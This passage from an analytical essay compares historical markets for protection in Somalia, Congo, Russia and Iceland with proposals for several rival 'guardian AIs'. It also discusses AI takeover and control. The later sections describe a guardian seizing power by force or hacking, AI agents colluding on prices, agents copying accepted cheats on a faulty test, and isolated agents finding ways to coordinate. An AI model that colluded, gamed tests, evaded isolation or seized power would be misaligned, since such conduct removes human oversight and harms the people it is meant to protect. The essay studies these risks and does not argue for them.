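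The figures also include Somaliland and Puntland, two northern regions with weak governments of their own. Some of the data are clearly unreliable. One of the 14 improvements is a fall in the share of babies with low birth weight from 16% to 0.3%, far below the rate in the richest countries. *Somalia After State Collapse* (Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh, 2008), which makes a similar comparison, warns readers to treat all such data with extreme caution.

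Leeson thinks Somalia was better off without a state than under Barre, but he accepts that his comparison can't prove what caused the improvement and that a government with limited powers might do better still. The figures make it hard to claim that life got worse in every way after 1991. We can learn little from them about the market for protection, because they don't separate the effects of militias from those of elders, charities and emigrants.

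### How the Islamic courts took Mogadishu

Businesspeople in Mogadishu began paying for Islamic courts in 1994. Each court served one sub-clan, whose gunmen enforced its judgments. The courts reduced crime, but the warlords tolerated them only while the courts stayed weak. When the head of the courts in the north of the city became a rival to the local warlord, Ali Mahdi, the warlord demoted him and closed the courts there.

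In 1999 leading merchants stopped paying their own clans' warlords, hired away the warlords' gunmen and put them under the command of the courts. The courts formed a first, loose union around 2000, according to Mapping Militants, but each still had authority only over its own people. A thief could rob a shipment in the next neighbourhood and run home, where his clan protected him. To stop this, a cleric named Sheikh Sharif arranged a merger of the city's twelve courts between 2004 and 2006.

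The merged courts could sell security to every clan, which no warlord could do. Ahmad estimates that 70% to 75% of Mogadishu's business community gave the courts money. The merchants also stopped funding the warlords, who could then no longer pay their men, and many of those men joined the courts. Early in 2006 a quarrel between two businessmen over El Ma'an port grew into open war. By June the courts held Mogadishu, which no one group had controlled since 1991, and within six months they held most of the countryside.

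Ahmad tested this explanation by surveying 1,003 Mogadishu businesspeople who had moved to Nairobi. Those who remembered paying more to the warlords were more likely to say they had done best under the courts, and those who remembered paying more to the courts were less likely to say so. Belief in Islamic law had no clear effect. But people may remember lower fees under rulers they liked, and only 20% chose the courts. Some 54% chose the years of the transitional government of 2000 to 2004, although that government had little power and they were still paying warlords. Another 16.5% preferred no government.

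In Mogadishu, customers created a monopoly by leaving their existing enforcers, because a single enforcer could clear the roads and catch thieves across clan boundaries. This is close to what Nozick predicted, whereas Friedman expects customers to prevent a monopoly by leaving any agency that becomes too powerful. The case also makes it harder to blame the war of 2006 on attempts to restore a government, as Leeson does. Foreign-backed politicians certainly made matters worse, but the courts were already merging and the warlords were losing customers.

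Nobody knows whether the courts could have kept their monopoly. Ethiopia saw them as a threat, and in December 2006 its army and the forces of a new transitional government attacked them. The International Crisis Group's briefing *Somalia: The Tough Part Is Ahead* reports that the courts collapsed in little more than a week and handed political leadership to clan leaders. MERIP's *There and Back Again in Somalia* (2007) describes this as a return to the country's earlier situation.

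Part of the courts' forces survived as al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group. Global Initiative (2022) reports that al-Shabaab collects taxes across southern Somalia, far beyond the areas it governs. People there may therefore pay both al-Shabaab and the government, without being free to choose between them.

While clans controlled the militias, Somali merchants had less choice of protector than Russian firms did, since nobody could easily change clans. The courts briefly widened that choice and then removed it. Russia had far more enforcers, with over 10,000 lawful protection companies besides the gangs, and their clients never all funded the same one. They had less need to, because Russia still had a state that could recover. In Somalia, a single enforcer emerged from the market for protection, and a foreign army destroyed it.

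### When armed groups begin to tax

In *On the Origins of the State*, the economist Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) measures when armed groups in eastern Congo stop raiding and start to govern. He uses the term "stationary bandit" for a group that holds a place by force and taxes it regularly. He and his team reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mines since 1995 by interviewing residents and training local experts.

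He then used two sudden price changes that had nothing to do with local politics. In 2000, demand linked to Sony's PlayStation 2 pushed the price of coltan, a metal ore, from $90 to $590 a kilogram. The price of gold rose steeply after 2006. In simplified form, his equation is:

outcome = village effect + year effect + c × (coltan here × log of coltan price) + g × (gold here × log of gold price)

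The outcome might be whether an armed group taxed the mine that year. The village effect removes lasting differences between villages, and the year effect removes anything that affected the whole region at once. The remaining comparison is whether coltan villages changed more than others when coltan became valuable, and whether gold villages did when gold became valuable.

Armed groups taxed coltan and gold differently because coltan is bulky and gold is easy to hide. A group could stop porters carrying coltan from the mine and charge them. When the price of coltan rose, armed groups fought over the mines, settled there, collected customs and provided protection. This happened mainly near airstrips, from which traders could ship the ore. When the price of gold rose, groups sold work permits to miners and settled in the villages where the miners' families spent their earnings. There they introduced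 poll taxes and market taxes, and set up offices and courts.

Sánchez de la Sierra found that villages did better under local militias or army units that ran private rackets, but not under groups from outside the area. He measured welfare by cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people who moved in. He found the same pattern when he used a 2003 peace deal, which made many groups withdraw, to separate the bandits' effect on villages from their choice of promising ones. Much of the evidence depends on people's memories of events more than ten years earlier, though his team cross-checked their accounts.

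Most of these groups held territory, like the lords in Konrad and Skaperdas's model, but they faced some competition. One had 2,377 fighters and officials and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It set its tax on businesses at 10% of turnover to compete with the Congolese government's rate.

Removing such a group can endanger the people it taxes. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, by Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, studied what happened when the Congolese army stopped rebels from collecting taxes. The rebels robbed the villagers they had previously preferred to tax. When the government negotiated with rebels instead, no such robberies followed, but new rebel groups appeared.

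## What the historical record suggests for several guardian AIs

In Mogadishu, merchants moved their money to one enforcer because many enforcers had served them badly. People who propose several guardian AIs fear a single enforcer that serves people badly and can't be replaced. They would divide enforcement power among several AI systems, each of which would watch the others as well as the people it protects. If one broke the rules, the rest would stop it.

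Nobody has run a system of several guardian AIs, so any lesson from chieftains and gangs is an inference from analogy. Experiments with existing AI agents can test only parts of that inference.

### Brin's case for rival AIs

The science-fiction writer David Brin is a prominent advocate of this idea. Brin (2023) complains in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* that nearly everyone in the field assumes one of three futures, in which AIs are the slaves of corporations, spread everywhere like a blob, or merge into one all-powerful machine. His Wired essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* compares these futures to feudalism, chaos and despotism.

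Brin's alternative is to make AIs compete and encourage them to report one another. He argues that people will soon be unable to follow what AIs are doing, so only other AIs will be quick enough to catch one that lies or cheats. The scheme requires AIs to be separate individuals, so he proposes giving each a "Soul Kernel" that others could query to check its identity. In the WIRED essay he compares it to the driver's licence in your wallet. Most of an AI's work could still happen outside its kernel.

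A judge who keeps a list of cheats can deter them only if they can't come back under another name. Medieval traders hardly had this problem, but without the identity check, an AI could send a new copy of itself to every deal.

In *Ah, the Unabomber*, Brin cites science, markets, democracy, courts and sports as institutions that use competition to hold powerful people to account. But most of these contests have an outside enforcer. Courts and markets rely on a state, and an election only settles who governs if the army accepts the result. Scientists do police one another mainly through reputation, but they are unarmed. Brin doesn't want a central agency to rule the AIs, so his examples are weak evidence about how AIs would behave without one. An AI that reports a rival also needs somebody who can act on the report.

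### Bostrom's routes to a single decision-maker

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy from inside or outside. In the abstract of the journal version (2006), he argues that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent agencies might never solve.

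He later asked whether a world with several superintelligent systems would stay that way. The blog Productivity Readers (2020), in its notes on a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, outlines two ways it might not. A second technological leap, after the one that produced the AIs, could give one of them a decisive advantage over the rest. Or the AIs could unite by treaty, which would spare them wars and arms races and let them divide the resources of space.

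The forum post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* makes the first route sound almost certain, arguing that several groups could hardly hold a decisive lead one after another because whoever had it first would use it to entrench themselves. That is too strong as a general rule, since the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use them to take over the world. But a guardian that expected its rivals to catch up within months would have less time to hesitate and more reason to fear what they would do with a lead.

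The treaty route resembles Nozick's prediction that evenly matched agencies will agree on a common court. It also makes Brin's position harder to distinguish from Bostrom's. If Brin's AIs jointly enforced one set of rules and no outsider could challenge them, they might count as a singleton. It would then matter a great deal whether a new guardian could still join on equal terms and whether people could still choose between guardians.

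### How many guardians and how evenly matched

Friedman thought that a conspiracy among two or three agencies might be practical, but not one among 10,000. The number of guardian AIs would probably be nearer the lower figure. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which people can use only through their developers. Even if a company runs a million copies of its model, they count as one enforcer here if they all follow the company's instructions.

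Hirshleifer's contest formula shows how much a small group depends on its members acting together. Suppose one of five equally strong guardians tries to seize power. The table shows its chance of winning at different values of *m*, which measures how decisive force is.

| | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four others oppose it | 33% | 20% | 2% |
| Two oppose it, two stay out | 41% | 33% | 11% |
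| Two join it, two oppose it | 55% | 60% | 77% |

Decisive force protects the other guardians if they unite, because the attacker then has almost no chance, but it helps the attacker if two of them change sides. Whether decisive force leads to monopoly, as is usually feared, therefore depends on whether the weaker guardians can rely on each other.

The guardian AIs also need to be fairly equal. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports October scores on a general index of AI ability. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55, and Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. The leading models, which came from four companies, were therefore within five points of each other.

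Outsiders who wanted to build their own guardian would probably start from an open-weight model, one whose learned parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long these models lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Other estimates for open-weight models in general are similar. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months.

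The gap in hacking ability matters more for a fight, and it may be wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracker put it at six to seven months in October. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

It is hard to say how much strength a lead of a few months gives. Mozilla calculates that a 4.4-month lead lets closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If fighting strength differed by the same ratio, the leader would have 64% of the two sides' combined strength and, with *m* at 3, an 84% chance of winning. Task length is only a rough stand-in for strength, and an owner with more chips can run more copies. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true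 leader could be further ahead than outsiders know.

### Whether a lead in hacking decides a fight

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported a very abrupt change between two generations of OpenAI's models. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. As Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, recounts, it took five months to design, build and secure. These were the results:

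| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If rival guardians fought by hacking, this would suggest that a small lead can matter a great deal, because a slight improvement past some threshold takes an attacker from getting nothing to winning every time. The AI Security Institute had reported only in April that a model had completed an attack on its small, weakly defended test network for the first time, so models went from beating a weak target to beating a hardened one in about the time that open-weight models lag behind the leading models in hacking.

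But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network to respond to the attack, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on how much it matters against an opponent who responds, and a guardian AI under attack would respond at machine speed. It could also search its own network for weaknesses beforehand.

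Other tests show a more gradual improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. On easy challenges, Astra's success rate was 63% and Sol's was 14%. On hard ones, Astra still did better, at 39% to Sol's 17%, but failed most of the time. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier.

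A guardian that shares its repairs with others could also expose those who install them late. Epoch AI found that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

Hacking could also make war less destructive. In the earlier example of two agencies, a war destroyed 20 of the 100 units they were fighting over, so both could gain from a peaceful division. A guardian that took over a rival's data centres through software might destroy only 2. The gain from settling would then shrink from 20 to 2, and a small misjudgment about who was stronger could lead to an attack. This is an inference from the model, and it would fail if the loser could destroy its own chips or retaliate by other means.

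### Whether people could leave a guardian

Changing AI providers is easy today, and in this respect AI looks more like private security than like eastern Congo. A company can often switch models by changing a few lines of code, and anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model without asking its developer.

A guardian would be harder to leave, because it would need access to its clients' systems and perhaps control of weapons or power supplies. Russian firms found it dangerous to change protectors once a gang's bookkeeper was in the office, and a guardian with its clients' passwords would be in a similar position. If the analogy holds, clients keep a real choice of guardian only if they can shut the old one out without its consent.

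People also differ in who counts as a client. In a scheme where a Chinese system watches Americans and an American system watches everyone else, people couldn't choose which system watches them. Governments would choose for them, much as Icelandic householders chose for their servants.

Letting clients switch freely may not be enough to keep several guardians in existence. An Icelandic chieftain had time for only so many disputes, which limited how many followers he could serve, but a popular AI can serve new clients as fast as its owner can get more chips. Clients could therefore move to the strongest guardian very quickly, each for good reasons, as Mogadishu's merchants did.

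### Who could judge between guardians

Icelandic chieftains often avoided war because powerful men with friends on both sides stepped in. Guardian AIs would lack such personal ties, but designers might create a similar restraint by having their clients live and work among each other. If two guardians protected people in the same cities and companies, each would harm some of its own clients by attacking the other. Two national guardians with separate populations would lack this restraint.

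Human judges could remain neutral but may be too slow. The Zurich arbitration between Naftogaz and Gazprom lasted from September 2022 to June 2025, while GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest break-in took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A human court might still work if some physical limit kept the guardians from acting before it ruled. Otherwise the court would rule after the fight, when one side would control the evidence.

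An AI judge would be fast enough, but it might share one side's biases, for example if it came from the same developer as one of the parties. An older or weaker model from an independent developer might be more trustworthy, but it might not understand what the stronger models had done. No historical arbitrator faced quite this problem. Jón Loptsson, for example, could understand a dispute over a wounded face as well as anyone.

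### Whether anyone stands above them

Existing AI companies compete peacefully, but states have authority over nearly all of them, so this is as weak a test as the peace between security firms. A developer can also withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

This common superior is worth keeping if people want several guardians to stay at peace. Hanson wanted a government to play this role for private law, but that government would need more force than any likely alliance of the agencies below it. If the guardians were much more capable than people, a human regulator might have authority over them only while they chose to obey, or while people controlled something the guardians needed, such as electricity.

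Russia is a more hopeful analogy, since its state kept an army and prisons through the 1990s and could later take back much of the protection trade. This suggests that governments would do better to keep some working police and armed forces of their own than to hand everything to the guardians at once. Even then, two guardians that answered to rival states would have no common superior, which would make them closer to the wardens of the Anglo-Scottish border.

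### Collusion and the spread of cheating

Cowen feared that the cooperation needed for peace would also support a cartel. Language models can reach cartel-like results without talking to each other. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), had AI agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each agent saw past prices and profits, wrote notes for itself and chose its next price. Nobody told the agents to collude, yet prices settled above the competitive level. The wording of the instructions affected prices, and a reminder that lower prices would sell more goods brought them down.

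Caplan and Stringham expected price-fixing to fail because each firm gains by undercutting. The agents in the experiments had a reason not to undercut, since they met the same rival repeatedly and could see its price. Guardians would also meet repeatedly, but they may not be able to see each other's secret deals, so the experiments are only suggestive about guardians.

Guardians might also fail to check one another because misconduct spreads. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test. An agent could report the fault, submit correct code that failed the test, or cheat by writing code just to pass it, which the instructions forbade. In one experiment, agents saw a record with zero, one or three accepted cheats by teammates, and the table gives the share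 that then cheated.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Punishing cheats did not reliably deter other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but honest agents who posted warnings kept it to 12%. In small teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

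Warnings worked much less well once a cheat had been accepted into the record, and 82% of agents cheated despite them. This suggests, by analogy, that the first unpunished violation matters most for guardians. Jón Loptsson's intervention may have mattered for the same reason, since other chieftains could see that even Sturla had to accept a customary award.

Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. This doesn't show that one developer's models are reliably honest, since Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The tasks were also narrow, and every agent in the networks followed the rule on a second problem.

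An informal follow-up, Mawer's *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (2026), suggests a different weakness. Mawer planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's coding agent on it 200 times. The agent never copied or removed the cheat. A guardian that behaved this way would stay honest itself but let a dishonest rival carry on.

Keeping guardians physically or digitally apart may not stop them from coordinating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes supposedly isolated agents that found a way to do so.

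### Copying

Bostrom expected the population of AIs to grow very quickly because software is easy to copy. A human agency has to recruit, train and pay more fighters, while a guardian AI needs chips and electricity to run more copies. A guardian with more hardware than its rivals could therefore gain an advantage in force within hours.

Copies with the same goal may also have less reason to leave the fighting to each other. Hausken found that rivals can coexist more easily when their members would rather let others fight. A guardian made of such copies would therefore be closer to Hirshleifer's single decision-maker, and more dangerous to its neighbours. This holds only if the copies keep the same goal. Vaid's agents had identical parameters but behaved differently depending on what they had seen.

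Copying can protect weaker guardians too. Unlike a murdered chieftain, a destroyed guardian could be restored from a backup. If every guardian had hidden backups, and owners with chips to run them, a surprise attack would be less likely to succeed permanently. But a rogue guardian could also keep backups, so the others might still have to watch for its return after defeating it.

### Shared training

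Guardian AIs may be more alike than human enforcers were. Human enforcers grew up in similar societies but had different upbringings, while AI systems often learn from much the same text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's output. This overlap in training could help keep the peace. Iceland's chieftains had a single law to appeal to, and guardians that interpreted rules alike would seldom reach opposite verdicts.

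Unfortunately, they might also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five guardians has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in its goals. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least three guardians have one is 0.9%. If all five come from the same training and succeed or fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single guardian. The five would then cost five times as much as one and provide no extra safety. They might also share security flaws, so an attack that worked on one might work on all.

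Guardians with very different training might catch more of each other's errors, but they would also disagree more often about the law. Designers can't fully escape this trade-off. History suggests that many enforcers can work more easily under one code than under several, which is a reason to vary how the systems learn while giving them the same written rules. Nobody knows how much independence that would preserve.

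### Reading a rival's code

Tannahelp could not check directly whether Dawn intended to honour the next verdict, so it had to rely on past behaviour and the promise of future business. Programs can do better if they can read one another's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that this can produce cooperation even between parties who will meet only once. In a simple version, each program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. Neither party can gain by switching to a different program, because the other's program would then cheat.

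If guardians could do something like this, they could make believable promises without a court or a long history of dealings. A strong guardian could reassure a weak one that it wouldn't attack next year.

Inspecting a guardian AI would be difficult. Today's models consist mostly of billions of learned numbers, and researchers can't reliably read a model's goals from them. A guardian would also have to prove that the code it displayed was the code it was running. Inspection might also show a rival the guardian's weak points, or give the rival enough information to copy it.

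Inspection would help guardians maintain a cartel as much as it would help them keep a peace agreement. If each guardian could read the others' code and check that they weren't planning to defect, secret discounts would no longer threaten the cartel Cowen describes. People would need to be able to read the same code, or the guardians would know far more about each other's promises than their clients did.

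### Merging goals by agreement

Chieftains could marry into each other's families or share a chieftaincy, but their heirs still quarrelled. Two AIs might replace themselves with one system that pursued a compromise between their goals, which would be an extreme version of Bostrom's treaty.

The incentive to merge can be strong. If two guardians had 60% and 40% chances of winning a destructive war, both would do better under a merged system that weighted their goals 60 to 40, because they would avoid the damage. Unlike an ordinary settlement between agencies, a merger would also guarantee that the weaker guardian's share wouldn't shrink as its rival grew, which would remove the weaker guardian's reason to attack early.

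For this to work, the guardians would have to build a successor that both sides can trust, a problem that none of the historical enforcers had to solve. Each would worry that the other had hidden something in the design. They would also have to agree on how much each side's strength should count, and a guardian that expected to grow stronger might prefer to wait.

A merger of this kind would end the rivalry without a battle, perhaps on terms fair to both guardians, but the people they protected might benefit less. Brin's plan relies on each guardian having a reason to expose the other's misconduct, and a merger would leave no other guardian to do so. To keep that protection, people would need a veto over mergers before the guardians were strong enough to ignore it.
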